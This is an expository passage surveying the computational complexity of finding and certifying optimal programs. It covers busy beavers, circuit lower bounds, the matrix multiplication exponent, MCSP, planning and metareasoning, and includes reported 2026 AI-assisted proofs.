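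Blanchard and colleagues counted about 1,214 undecided six-state machines and, aware that Brady's prediction had failed, predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(6). The August 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* reports fewer than 1,000. According to BusyBeaverWiki, progress sped up in September, largely because contributors were using AI to solve machines. S(6) was still unknown in late October 2026.

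For large enough n, the usual axioms of set theory, ZF, can't determine the value of S(n). A programmer can build a Turing machine that lists every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Suppose this machine has n states and ZF proves that S(n) is some number k. ZF could also prove that the machine doesn't halt within k steps, and therefore that it never halts. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

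BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* tracks the smallest such machine found so far. The first, in 2016, had 7,910 states. The record stood at 432 in August 2025 and fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, reaching 215. ChatGPT and Claude assisted in several of the steps. A table for 215 states fits into about 525 bytes. Because this 215-state machine exists, ZF can't prove the value of S(215), or of S(n) for any larger n. ZF can prove the value of S(5), so the first value it can't prove is in the range from S(6) to S(215). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson conjectures that it is no later than S(20).

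This kind of unprovability depends on unlimited tape and time, so it doesn't affect the chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, as long as its working memory and playing time are also limited. If the designer specifies the opponents exactly, a list of every program's score would be a proof, but it would be far too long to write out. A usable certificate has to rule out most programs without examining each one.

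### Lower bounds and the natural-proofs barrier

A lower bound on running time rules out all faster programs at once. Sorting by comparisons has such a bound, but few like it have been proved for less restricted kinds of program.

A standard setting for this problem is Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. In 1949, Claude Shannon showed that most yes-or-no functions of n bits need circuits of roughly 2^n/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. This counting argument gives no example of such a function. For explicitly defined functions that can be computed efficiently, the best lower bound in 2022 was about 3.1n gates, which Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved.

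In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich offered an explanation for the slow progress. To prove that a function has no small circuit, researchers usually look for a property that the function has and that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if a fairly large share of all functions have the property and an algorithm can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's complete table of 2^n values. They found that the proofs of the known lower bounds for restricted kinds of circuit fit this pattern.

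Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but whose tables no efficient test should be able to distinguish from random ones. A natural property would give such a test, because random tables would have it fairly often and pseudorandom ones, which come from small circuits, would never have it. So if sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no natural proof can show that a function needs more than polynomially many gates.

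The barrier applies to only one style of proof, so lower bounds might still be provable in another way. It also relies on an unproved assumption about cryptography. Still, it gave researchers reason to expect that certifying the speed of the best program for a natural task would remain out of reach for a long time.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4

Matrix multiplication was a leading example of the gap between the best known method and the best known lower bound. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n grids of numbers in about n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The lowest exponent that algorithms can reach or come arbitrarily close to is called ω. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries. Nobody had proved a higher lower bound for ω, and many researchers expected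 it to be exactly 2.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In early October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that algorithms can come arbitrarily close to this exponent, and on 24 November it proved that none can do better. By then, mathematicians had re-proved the October result in several ways. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

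Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument for the lower bound of 9/4. It concerns tensor networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A tensor network performs a calculation by linking many small tables of numbers. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to shrink these networks repeatedly until they were smaller than the minimum size given by a separate theorem. The argument therefore covers every possible algorithm without enumerating any, unlike the busy beaver proof.

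In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not expected a proof that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than a proof that P differs from NP. On the same day, OpenAI released a second pair of matching bounds, for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The best method since the 1960s had taken about N log N operations, but the minimum number of linear operations is about N times the square root of log N, up to a small change in the power of the logarithm. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that add and multiply numbers. Aaronson now thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

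The theorem that Lean checked covers programs that perform a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one step. The outputs must equal the matrix product as an exact algebraic identity. For such programs, the exponent is 9/4 over every field (a number system with the usual arithmetic). OpenAI's paper also allows division and proves that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, this means at least 500 million, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. The Lean version does not include division or the bound for each n.

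An algorithm with the optimal exponent may not be the best choice at any practical size. One that takes a million times n^(9/4) operations has the optimal exponent, but the schoolbook method needs fewer until n reaches 100 million. Having the optimal exponent is also a looser standard than asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows only a constant factor in machine speed. A program that takes n^(9/4) · log n operations has the optimal exponent, but one that takes n^(9/4) operations would eventually beat it, even if the faster program ran on a machine slower by any fixed factor.

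The model doesn't count some of the work that real chips do, such as moving data between memory and processor. Real chips also do many operations at once, and they round their results, while the theorem requires exact ones. A program that manipulates the individual bits of the matrix entries falls outside the model. So the theorem can't prove that a matrix routine is the best program for a particular computer.

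### A circuit bound hidden in the same paper

Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that the part of the proof about lists also implies a lower bound for Boolean circuits that solve element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. This bound grows slightly faster than the input, whereas earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to it, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, drawing on their account in *New Scientist*.

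OpenAI had formalised the bound in Lean only for tensor networks. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplies the missing step, a Lean proof that any Boolean circuit converts into such a network with only a proportional increase in size. The resulting theorem concerns lists of 2^w words, with n bits in total. For some constant η greater than zero, and for all sufficiently large w, every circuit that solves the problem has more than

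(n · w^η − 3n) / 4

gates. Since w is close to log n, the bound grows like n(log n)^η.

The proof shows that η exists but gives no value for it. If η were 0.01, the formula would stay below zero until w passed 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, far larger than any list that could exist. The bound is also much smaller than the superpolynomial bounds that Razborov and Rudich's barrier concerns.

It also does not immediately give a lower bound on running time. The standard conversion turns a Turing machine that runs for T steps into a circuit of about T log T gates. Unless η is greater than 1, the extra logarithm cancels the gain, and the theorem does not rule out a program that checks a list in time proportional to its length.

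## The cost of checking and shrinking programs on finite machines

When an agent has fixed memory and a deadline, a checker can go through every case, so the obstacle is the computation this takes rather than undecidability. Complexity theorists usually study how much computation is needed for Boolean circuits, the networks of gates introduced above in the discussion of lower bounds.

A circuit can represent an agent program that makes one decision. The percept history enters as n bits, AND, OR and NOT gates combine them, and the output wires carry the action. The standard conversion mentioned earlier turns any program with a time limit into such a circuit. A circuit has no loops, so it always produces an answer. For an episode with more than one decision, the designer can chain copies of the circuit and pass the agent's internal state from each copy to the next.

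Suppose a circuit controls the brakes of a delivery cart. It receives 100 sensor bits and outputs 1 to brake or 0 to keep going. A single run shows whether it brakes on one input, but finding out whether it brakes on at least one input may take 2^100 runs, which would last 40 billion years at a trillion runs a second. Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would prove P = NP.

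Testing for optimality is at least as hard. Given any circuit C and a controller that takes the same inputs and always makes the best choice, we can build an agent that follows the controller except where C outputs 1, and there makes the opposite choice. If every input can occur and a wrong choice always reduces performance, this agent is optimal exactly when C never outputs 1. The construction is the same as for the lamp-game agent, with "C outputs 1 somewhere" in place of "P halts". Like that one, it needs spare room on the machine, here for C's gates.

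### Properties that depend on a count

A finite version of Rice's theorem can't hold for every non-trivial property. In *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, Chapman and Williams (2021) give the counterexample "the circuit outputs 1 on input x", which is non-trivial but can be decided by running the circuit once on x.

Borchert and Stephan (2000), in *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Circuit Complexity Theory*, therefore considered only counting properties, which depend solely on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Two examples are "the cart never brakes" and "the cart brakes on an even number of inputs". They proved that every non-trivial counting property is UP-hard. UP contains the NP questions for which every "yes" has exactly one certificate. For example, the question of whether a number has a prime factor below k is in UP, with the number's list of prime factors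 as the certificate. A fast test for even one non-trivial counting property would therefore let us factor large numbers quickly and break RSA encryption.

The proof uses the fact that for any non-trivial counting property there is a number ℓ such that circuits accepting ℓ inputs have the property and circuits accepting ℓ + 1 do not, or vice versa. Suppose a circuit C accepts either no input or exactly one, and we want to know which. We build a new circuit by adding one input bit to C. When the bit is 0, the new circuit behaves like C, and when it is 1, the new circuit accepts exactly ℓ settings of the original input bits. The new circuit therefore accepts ℓ inputs if C accepts none and ℓ + 1 if C accepts one, so testing it for the property distinguishes the two cases.

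The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it shows only that these tests are at least as hard as UP. Allowing randomness gives a stronger result. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found a way to add random constraints to a circuit so that, if the original circuit accepts any input, there is a reasonable chance that the constrained one accepts exactly one. With their method, a fast test for any non-trivial counting property would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

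In *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Hemaspaandra and Rothe asked how far the result extends without randomness. The test is coNP-hard if only finitely many counts have the property, as with "never brakes", and NP-hard if all but finitely many do. For the remaining properties, they raised the lower bound from the difficulty of questions with at most one certificate to that of questions with any fixed maximum number.

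They proved a still stronger bound for properties like evenness, where a fast procedure can produce arbitrarily large counts with the property and arbitrarily large counts without it. Testing such a property is hard for SPP, the class of questions where the number of certificates is either a known power of two or one more than that. A similar bound for "never brakes" is unlikely, because it would mean that a polynomial-time algorithm that gets answers to NP questions in a single step could solve every problem in SPP.

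### Does it help to read the code?

A tester who can only submit inputs to the cart's controller needs about 2^n trials to rule out a single braking input. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, studies whether code can be made unintelligible without changing what it does, and conjectures that having the circuit diagram gives a tester no essential advantage. The conjecture, which the paper calls a "scaled-down Rice's theorem" and which is now usually called the Black-Box Hypothesis, is that if a fast randomised algorithm can decide a property of a circuit's behaviour from its code, another such algorithm can decide it from queries and the circuit's size alone.

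The hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, since no fast algorithm can decide satisfiability from queries. That makes it very hard to prove. Barak and colleagues themselves refuted a version of it, assuming one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography depends on them.

Their counterexample uses circuits that reveal a hidden password to anyone who feeds them their own code. A fast algorithm that has the code can therefore distinguish these circuits from lookalikes without the password, while a tester limited to queries would have to guess the password. A circuit has fewer input wires than its description has bits, so the algorithm feeds in the code gate by gate, in encrypted form, and the encryption needs one-way functions. The algorithm only has to be right about these two kinds of circuits, whereas the original hypothesis concerns properties that a fast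 algorithm can decide for every circuit. Chapman and Williams still called that hypothesis a major open problem in 2021.

In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when circuit satisfiability is easy, and they prove part of this. A property is sensitive at a circuit if changing the circuit's output on any one of many inputs would change whether the circuit has the property. Optimality is as sensitive as possible when every situation has a single best action, because changing any one output of an optimal agent makes it suboptimal.

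Their theorem assumes that a fast algorithm can decide from a circuit's code whether the circuit has some property, and that for some fairly small circuit, changing the output on any one of exponentially many inputs would change whether the property holds. Satisfiability for n-input circuits of up to 2^o(n) gates could then be decided by circuits of size 2^o(n), which grows more slowly than any fixed exponential. The deciding circuits may differ for each n, and the theorem gives no efficient way to find them.

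The proof first uses Valiant and Vazirani's method to restrict the original circuit to at most one accepted input, and moves that input to a random position. It then flips the sensitive circuit's output at that position. If this changes the test's result, the original circuit accepts at least one input.

In 2017 this was evidence that refuting the hypothesis would be hard, because the consequence would contradict a version of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). ETH holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas built from three-variable clauses, needs time 2^cn for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the field, Lance Fortnow gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial multiplied by

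2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, this is no better than 2^n for any formula with between 16 and 65,536 variables.

The theorem of Impagliazzo and colleagues would still have a striking consequence, because it covers circuits with vastly more gates than inputs. The new algorithm offers no advantage on such circuits, since turning a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for every gate.

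Chapman and Williams proved the hypothesis outright for very weak testers, including circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. Such a tester can't compute parity, which is whether an odd number of its input bits are 1. Suppose it could decide some non-trivial property of circuits' behaviour. Take a circuit C₁ with the property and a circuit C₂ without it. For any string y, we can write a circuit that computes the parity of y, then behaves like C₁ if the parity is odd and like C₂ if it is even. The tester's verdict on this circuit would reveal the parity of y, which is a contradiction.

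This is a genuine finite version of Rice's theorem that covers all non-trivial properties and relies on no unproved assumptions. But the testers it applies to are too weak to run the circuits they read.

### How evaluating, finding and certifying scale

Suppose the machine has room for s gates and the designer wants the circuit with the highest value. The difficulty of finding that circuit depends on how the environment is described.

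In the simplest case, the designer has a list of every possible episode, with all chance events fixed, and a weight for each. Evaluating a circuit means running it on each episode and adding up the weighted scores. With 1,000 one-decision episodes and 10,000 gates, that takes ten million gate operations, a trivial amount. A search, however, has about 2^300,000 circuit descriptions to consider, because each gate takes roughly 30 bits to describe, mostly to specify where its two inputs come from. Deciding whether some circuit reaches a threshold θ is in NP, because a circuit that reaches it is a certificate that can be checked by evaluating it. Deciding whether a given circuit is optimal is in coNP, because a better circuit would be a short proof that it isn't.

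A list is often impractical. The designer may instead have a compact simulator, a circuit that takes m random bits and plays out an episode. With m = 100 there are 2^100 episodes, and deciding whether the average score reaches θ means counting over all of them. This counting adds a PP step to the complexity of each task.

| Question | Episodes listed | Compact simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Does this circuit reach θ? | P | PP |
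| Does any circuit of at most s gates reach θ? | NP | NP^PP |
| Is this circuit at least as good as every other of at most s gates? | coNP | coNP^PP |

This assumes that s is at most polynomial in the length of the environment's description. The simulator column follows the pattern for probabilistic planning described earlier. The search question is NP^PP-complete even for agents that receive no percepts and output a fixed string.

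Much of the difficulty in the PP step comes from requiring an exact answer. If scores lie between 0 and 1, about 38,000 random episodes are enough to estimate one circuit's value to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, however large m is. But sampling can't reliably distinguish two circuits whose values differ by 2^−100, and a claim of exact optimality depends on differences that small.

### The smallest circuit for a table of best actions

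When the episodes are listed, the search problem is in NP, which gives only an upper bound on its difficulty. Whether it is also NP-hard depends on how much of the agent's behaviour is specified.

Consider a robot that sees two lamps and should press a button when exactly one is lit.

| Left lamp | Right lamp | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Wait |
| Off | On | Press |
| On | Off | Press |
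| On | On | Wait |

If the machine has AND and OR gates, and NOT gates are not counted, the smallest circuit that presses the button only when exactly one lamp is lit has three gates: (left OR right) AND NOT (left AND right). On a machine with room for only two gates, no program gets all four rows of the table right. A single OR gate gets three right, so it is a bounded-optimal program if the rows are equally likely, although it wrongly presses the button when both lamps are lit. If the machine also has exclusive-or gates, one of them gets all four rows right.

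The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide whether some circuit of at most s gates reproduces a given complete table of 2^n rows. MCSP is in NP because checking a proposed circuit against every row takes polynomial time. It is very probably not in P, because a fast algorithm for it would break pseudorandom functions, as a natural property would in Razborov and Rudich's argument.

Whether MCSP is NP-complete is a separate question that dates back to at least the early 1970s. Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook, delayed publishing then partly because he hoped to include this problem. *MCSP Tutorial* describes one reason a proof is difficult. Cody Murray and Ryan Williams showed that if MCSP is NP-hard under ordinary polynomial-time reductions, then EXP ≠ ZPP, which means that some problem solvable in exponential time has no fast randomised algorithm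 that never errs. Complexity theorists believe that EXP ≠ ZPP but have long been unable to prove it.

There is partial evidence both for and against the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) being NP-complete. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) proves NP-hardness for a version in which circuits can also look up entries in a shared random table. *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2024) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, approximate versions are not NP-complete under reductions that also translate certificates. These versions ask only whether a truth table has a small circuit or needs a much larger one.

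In March 2026 it was still open whether the circuit minimisation problem (MCSP) is NP-complete, as *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) noted. OpenAI's release of 6 October solved 372 open problems, but MCSP is not among the theoretical computer science results that Fortnow picks out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Eight days after the release, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) still described MINKT, a close relative of MCSP, as not known to be NP-complete. MINKT asks whether a program of at most s bits can print a given string within t steps. MCSP's status was therefore probably unchanged.

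The version with blanks in the table matters more for agents, because a designer can usually leave many rows blank. Some situations never arise, and in others either action will do. If the robot's two lamps are never lit together, for example, the last row can be blank, and a single OR gate matches all the others. Shuichi Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard when the table may have blanks. His reduction uses randomness, so a fast algorithm for this problem would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP.

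Hirahara starts from the problem of satisfying a formula without negations using as few true variables as possible. Each variable gets its own random function, which is too irregular to compress. The table is built so that a circuit can fill it in correctly by storing the functions for a set of variables that satisfies the formula. Storing more functions takes more gates, so the smallest satisfying set can be found from the smallest circuit. Program search over listed episodes is therefore also NP-hard, because matching every non-blank row is the same as getting a perfect score.

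Hirahara's theorem does not rely on ETH, but some related results do. *The Minimum Formula Size Problem is (ETH) Hard*, another paper by Ilango, concerns complete tables and formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) appeared three months before ETH was refuted. The reductions in such papers remain correct, but they no longer prove hardness because they need ETH to do so. The hardness results may still be true, and because the new 3-SAT algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential, some reductions may yield weaker bounds from a weaker assumption.

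### Shrinking a program that already works

A designer may have a working program rather than a table, and want the smallest program that behaves identically. For example, the formula "(x and y) or (x and z)" mentions variables four times, while the equivalent "x and (y or z)" mentions them three times. No equivalent formula can have fewer mentions, because the result depends on all three variables. Larger formulas rarely have such a simple certificate of minimality.

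In 2008, David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved that deciding whether a formula has an equivalent of at most a given size is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. This is the class of questions of the form "is there a short string such that, for every other short string, an easily checked condition holds?" Here the first string is the smaller formula, the second is an input, and the condition is that the two formulas agree on that input. The same pattern made polynomial running time hard to recognise, but here everything is finite. The proof uses reductions that may query the problem several times, and it needs no unproved assumption.

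Finding the smallest equivalent of a formula is harder than working from a complete table, unless NP equals coNP. A proposed replacement can be checked against a table in one pass through the rows, but the table for a formula of 100 variables has 2^100 rows, and confirming that two formulas agree is coNP-complete. A perfect size-optimising compiler for formulas is possible because the table is finite, but if P ≠ NP it can't always be fast.

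### Typical cases

All these theorems concern the worst case. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow notes that current tools often solve practical instances of NP-complete problems such as satisfiability, and treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches. Fortnow adds in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if P ≠ NP were proved, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

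Typical cases can also be hard. If a designer fills a table with the output of a secure cipher under a random key, the table has a small circuit, but nobody without the key can find that circuit efficiently.

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed that one-way functions, which much of cryptography relies on, exist if and only if it is mildly hard on average to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a completely random string within a polynomial time limit. "Mildly" means that every fast randomised algorithm errs on at least some small fraction of n-bit strings, such as 1/n². *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates this result.

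This allows an algorithm to be right almost always, and on random strings it is easy to be nearly right. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are more than 10 bits shorter than an n-bit string, so fewer than one such string in 1,000 can be produced by one of these programs. An algorithm that always answers "about n bits" will therefore seldom be far wrong on random strings. But a table of good actions in a structured environment is likely to be one of the rare compressible strings, and its difficulty depends on the kind of structure it has.

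## Whether the program search is harder than the original decision problem

Finding the best program can be harder or easier than solving the original decision problem. Limiting the program leaves fewer candidates to search, but it can also stop the designer from treating each situation separately, so that many easy choices have to be solved together as one large problem.

To compare the two tasks fairly, we need pairs of problems that share an environment and differ only in whether the program has a size limit. Most of the results for environments whose state the agent can see come from *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) surveys the results for hidden states and adds a new one. Each entry below gives the difficulty of deciding whether a program can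 achieve a given value. "Small" means at most polynomial in the length of the environment's description.

| Environment | No limit on the program | Small programs only | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game against a known automaton | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Harder |
| Visible states, listed one by one | P-complete | NP-complete | Harder |
| Visible states, compact description, polynomially many actions | PSPACE-complete | NP^PP-complete | Easier |
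| Visible states, compact description, no limit on actions | EXP-complete | PSPACE-complete | Easier |
| Hidden states, listed, limited number of actions | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete | Easier |
| Hidden states, listed, endless | Undecidable | NP-complete; with randomness, NP-hard and in PSPACE | Easier |

P-complete problems still have fast algorithms. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. "Harder" and "easier" assume that the classes in a row differ, which mathematicians have proved for the last row but only expect for the others. All six rows limit the program's size but ignore its running time, so they capture only part of bounded optimality.

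### When the limit makes the problem harder

If the agent can see the current state and the designer has a list of all the states, linear programming finds the best action for each state in polynomial time. An agent with enough memory can store all these actions. A smaller program has to take the same action in several states, so the designer must also work out which states can share an action with the least loss in performance.

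Suppose a sandwich machine serves one customer, drawn at random from Ann, Ben and Cara. It can add cheese, tomato, both or neither. Ann accepts any sandwich that has cheese or tomato. Ben accepts any that has tomato or lacks cheese. Cara accepts any that has cheese or lacks tomato.

| Recipe | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese and tomato | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheese only | Yes | No | Yes |
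| Tomato only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes |

A machine that can identify the customer and has room for three recipes is easy to program, because the designer can satisfy each customer separately. If the machine has room for only one recipe, the designer must find one that suits everybody, which here is cheese and tomato. If a fourth customer, Dan, rejects only sandwiches with both cheese and tomato, every recipe disappoints exactly one of the four customers, so the best single recipe succeeds three times in four. A machine that can identify the customer and has room for four recipes would still satisfy everyone.

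A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, and finding one that satisfies every clause is the satisfiability problem. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* uses this problem to prove that finding a plan of limited size is NP-hard. The environment picks one clause of the formula at random, and the plan then sets the variables one at a time. The size limit leaves room for only one sequence of actions, so the plan can't branch according to which clause was picked.

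For plans that may contain loops, the difficulty disappears once the plan can have as many steps as there are states or actions, whichever is fewer. One step per action is enough because each step holds an action, and each arrow leaving it lists the states in which the agent should follow that arrow. This measure of size counts the steps but not the lists, so a designer would reach the size limit sooner if every bit counted.

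Game theorists found the same pattern in repeated games. An automaton is a player with a fixed number of internal states. In each state it makes a particular move, then changes state according to the opponent's move. Itzhak Gilboa showed in 1988 that finding the best reply to a known automaton takes polynomial time. Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1992 that the problem becomes NP-complete if the replying automaton can have only a limited number of states.

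For example, suppose the opponent repeats left, left, right, and the agent earns a point whenever it makes the same move at the same time. An automaton with three states can match every move. To do the same with two states, one would have to play left and the other right. The automaton would then be in the same state on both lefts and see the same move each time, so it would go to the same next state. But the correct next move is left after the first left and right after the second. A two-state automaton therefore misses at least one move in every three, and does no better than a one-state automaton that always plays left.

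### When the limit makes the problem easier

An environment with a compact description can have too many states to list. A hundred yes-or-no facts give 2^100 states, and the only policies that reach the required value may take exponential space to write down. A size limit lets the designer ignore policies that large. A small plan also serves as its own certificate if the checker can evaluate it.

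This is why limiting the plan's size lowers the difficulty from EXP to PSPACE when the agent may take any number of actions, and from PSPACE to NP^PP when it may take only polynomially many. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* notes that the problem without this limit is EXP-hard only because some environments need plans that exceed it. The limited problem is easier partly because it requires only the best small plan, which may be a poor one.

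Hidden states have a similar effect. An agent that can't see the current state has to rely on its history of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are about 10^15 histories after 50 steps, and the best action may differ between them. Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning of this kind over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the version with no limit on steps is undecidable.

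If the program must be a small deterministic controller with a fixed set of internal states, the infinite-horizon version becomes NP-complete. A checker can evaluate a proposed controller by solving a system of linear equations. This restriction therefore turns a problem that no algorithm can solve into one that a very slow algorithm can.

### Randomness improves the agent and complicates the search

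Randomness can help an agent that has little memory. The simplest random agent sees nothing, remembers nothing, and draws its action from the same probabilities at every step. Vlassis and colleagues call this a stochastic blind controller, and they prove that finding the best probabilities is NP-hard.

A small version of the construction has four towns, A, B, C and D, in that order on a ring road. Each day the agent visits one town, and it receives a penalty of 1 if that town is the same as the previous day's or next to it on the road.

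| Agent | Average payment per day |
|---|---|
| Sees where it is and always crosses to the opposite town | 0 |
| Blind, always picks A | 1 |
| Blind, picks all four towns equally often | 3/4 |
| Blind, picks A and C equally often | 1/2 |

The last blind agent pays only when it repeats a town, and no blind agent does better. In general, the lowest possible payment is 1 divided by the size of the largest set of towns in which no two are adjacent. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved the underlying formula in 1965. Computing the best probabilities would therefore also give the size of that set, and finding that size is NP-hard.

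The task on these maps is easy for an agent that can see, and for a blind agent that can remember yesterday's town. The limit on memory that makes infinite-horizon planning decidable in general is also what makes these maps hard. If the blind agent can't use randomness, the search is trivial again, because the designer only has to try each action and keep the best, but the resulting agent incurs a penalty every day.

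Randomness also makes certification harder, because the best probabilities may involve square roots with no finite decimal form. Vlassis and colleagues show that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. As of 2011, nobody had shown that this square-root problem is in NP. The difficulty comes from requiring an exact comparison, and their hardness results don't establish how hard it is to find a nearly optimal random controller.

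### Choosing what to think about

In the examples so far, an agent loses nothing by thinking for too long. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) study agents that have limited time for deliberation and must decide how to use it, a problem called metareasoning. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, they show that three simple versions of this problem are hard.

The first concerns a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities before morning. Its routing program can improve the plan for any city, and the company knows exactly how much it would save after each hour of computing. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. A sixth hour changes the whole schedule, because the best choice is then to spend all six hours on the third city and save 4.

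Dividing the time optimally among tasks is NP-complete. The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each item becomes a routing task that shows no improvement during a set-up period, then improves steadily up to a maximum. The division would be easy if each extra hour on a task brought less improvement than the hour before.

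The hardness is also mild. If the company divides its time into N equal slots among m cities, it can fill in a table of the best savings for each number of cities and slots in about m·N² operations. For three cities and 300 one-minute slots, that is 270,000 operations, which take a computer far less than a second. The problem becomes hard only when the number of slots is enormous compared with the length of its description.

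In the second version, a robot must choose whether to dig for gold worth 5, silver worth 3 or copper worth 2, or stay put for a utility of 1. The chances of finding the metals are 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2 respectively. The silver test takes three units of time, and the gold and copper tests take two each. The gold test is slightly unreliable. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, because only gold is worth more. Otherwise it should test for copper.

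Once the tests are done, choosing an action only requires comparing four numbers. But choosing which test to run first is NP-hard in general, even when every option needs at most one test and every result is worth −1, 0 or 1.

In the third version, the agent has one question to settle and several tests that could help. For example, a robot at the edge of a gap needs to know whether the gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. The robot can check whether it is indoors, drop an object and listen, or look for a way round. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, but if it has time for two, it should drop the object first. This gives an expected utility of 5/12, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the other tests. Choosing the best tests is PSPACE-hard in general, and still NP-hard when the true state determines the result of every test.

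Two problems in the same complexity class can also require different amounts of computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) studies an agent that has to reach a goal when its actions have uncertain effects. Deciding how long to plan is P-complete and planning itself is in P, but deciding how long to plan takes appreciably more computation than planning does. The agent would then have to decide how to divide its time between the two, which begins the regress that bounded optimality avoids.

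Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that an agent can't always follow the policy that decision theory recommends. They don't reject metareasoning on these grounds, but suggest methods that are usually fast or only approximately optimal. A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to solve these problems exactly at run time. It can follow a stored rule of thumb, but somebody or something has to find a good rule.

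### Can evolution find the program?

Psychologists face this question when they explain human thinking as a good use of a limited brain. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapt bounded optimality for this purpose. Their ideal heuristic for a situation is the one, among those the brain can run, that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

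They point out that a person who had to find the best heuristic before every decision would be worse off than one who simply worked out the decision. In their account, evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the searching, and the person just runs the heuristic. They also expect the result to be imperfect, since these processes have limits.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, reply that this only moves the difficulty from the person to evolution. They define an adaptation problem with the following inputs:

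- a set of situations S, a set of actions, and a perception function p that gives the agent's representation of each situation;
- a function m that scores the chosen actions in each situation from 0 to 1;
- a class of permitted architectures, where an architecture C is a set of rules for turning representations into actions;
- a minimum average score v_min above 0, and a maximum cost d_max.

The task is to find an architecture C in the permitted class that satisfies

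(1/|S|) · Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v_min and cost(C) ≤ d_max

where the sum runs over all situations s in S. In the terms used here, an architecture in this sense is an agent program, and the class describes what the machine can run. Because v_min can be any positive number, the definition covers organisms that merely do well enough.

They apply the definition to three theories of the mind, all of which guarantee fast thinking. In the adaptive toolbox theory, people use simple heuristics that ignore most of the available information. In massive modularity, the mind consists of many specialised modules that each use only a little information. Resource-rational architectures trade the quality of their decisions against the computation needed to make them.

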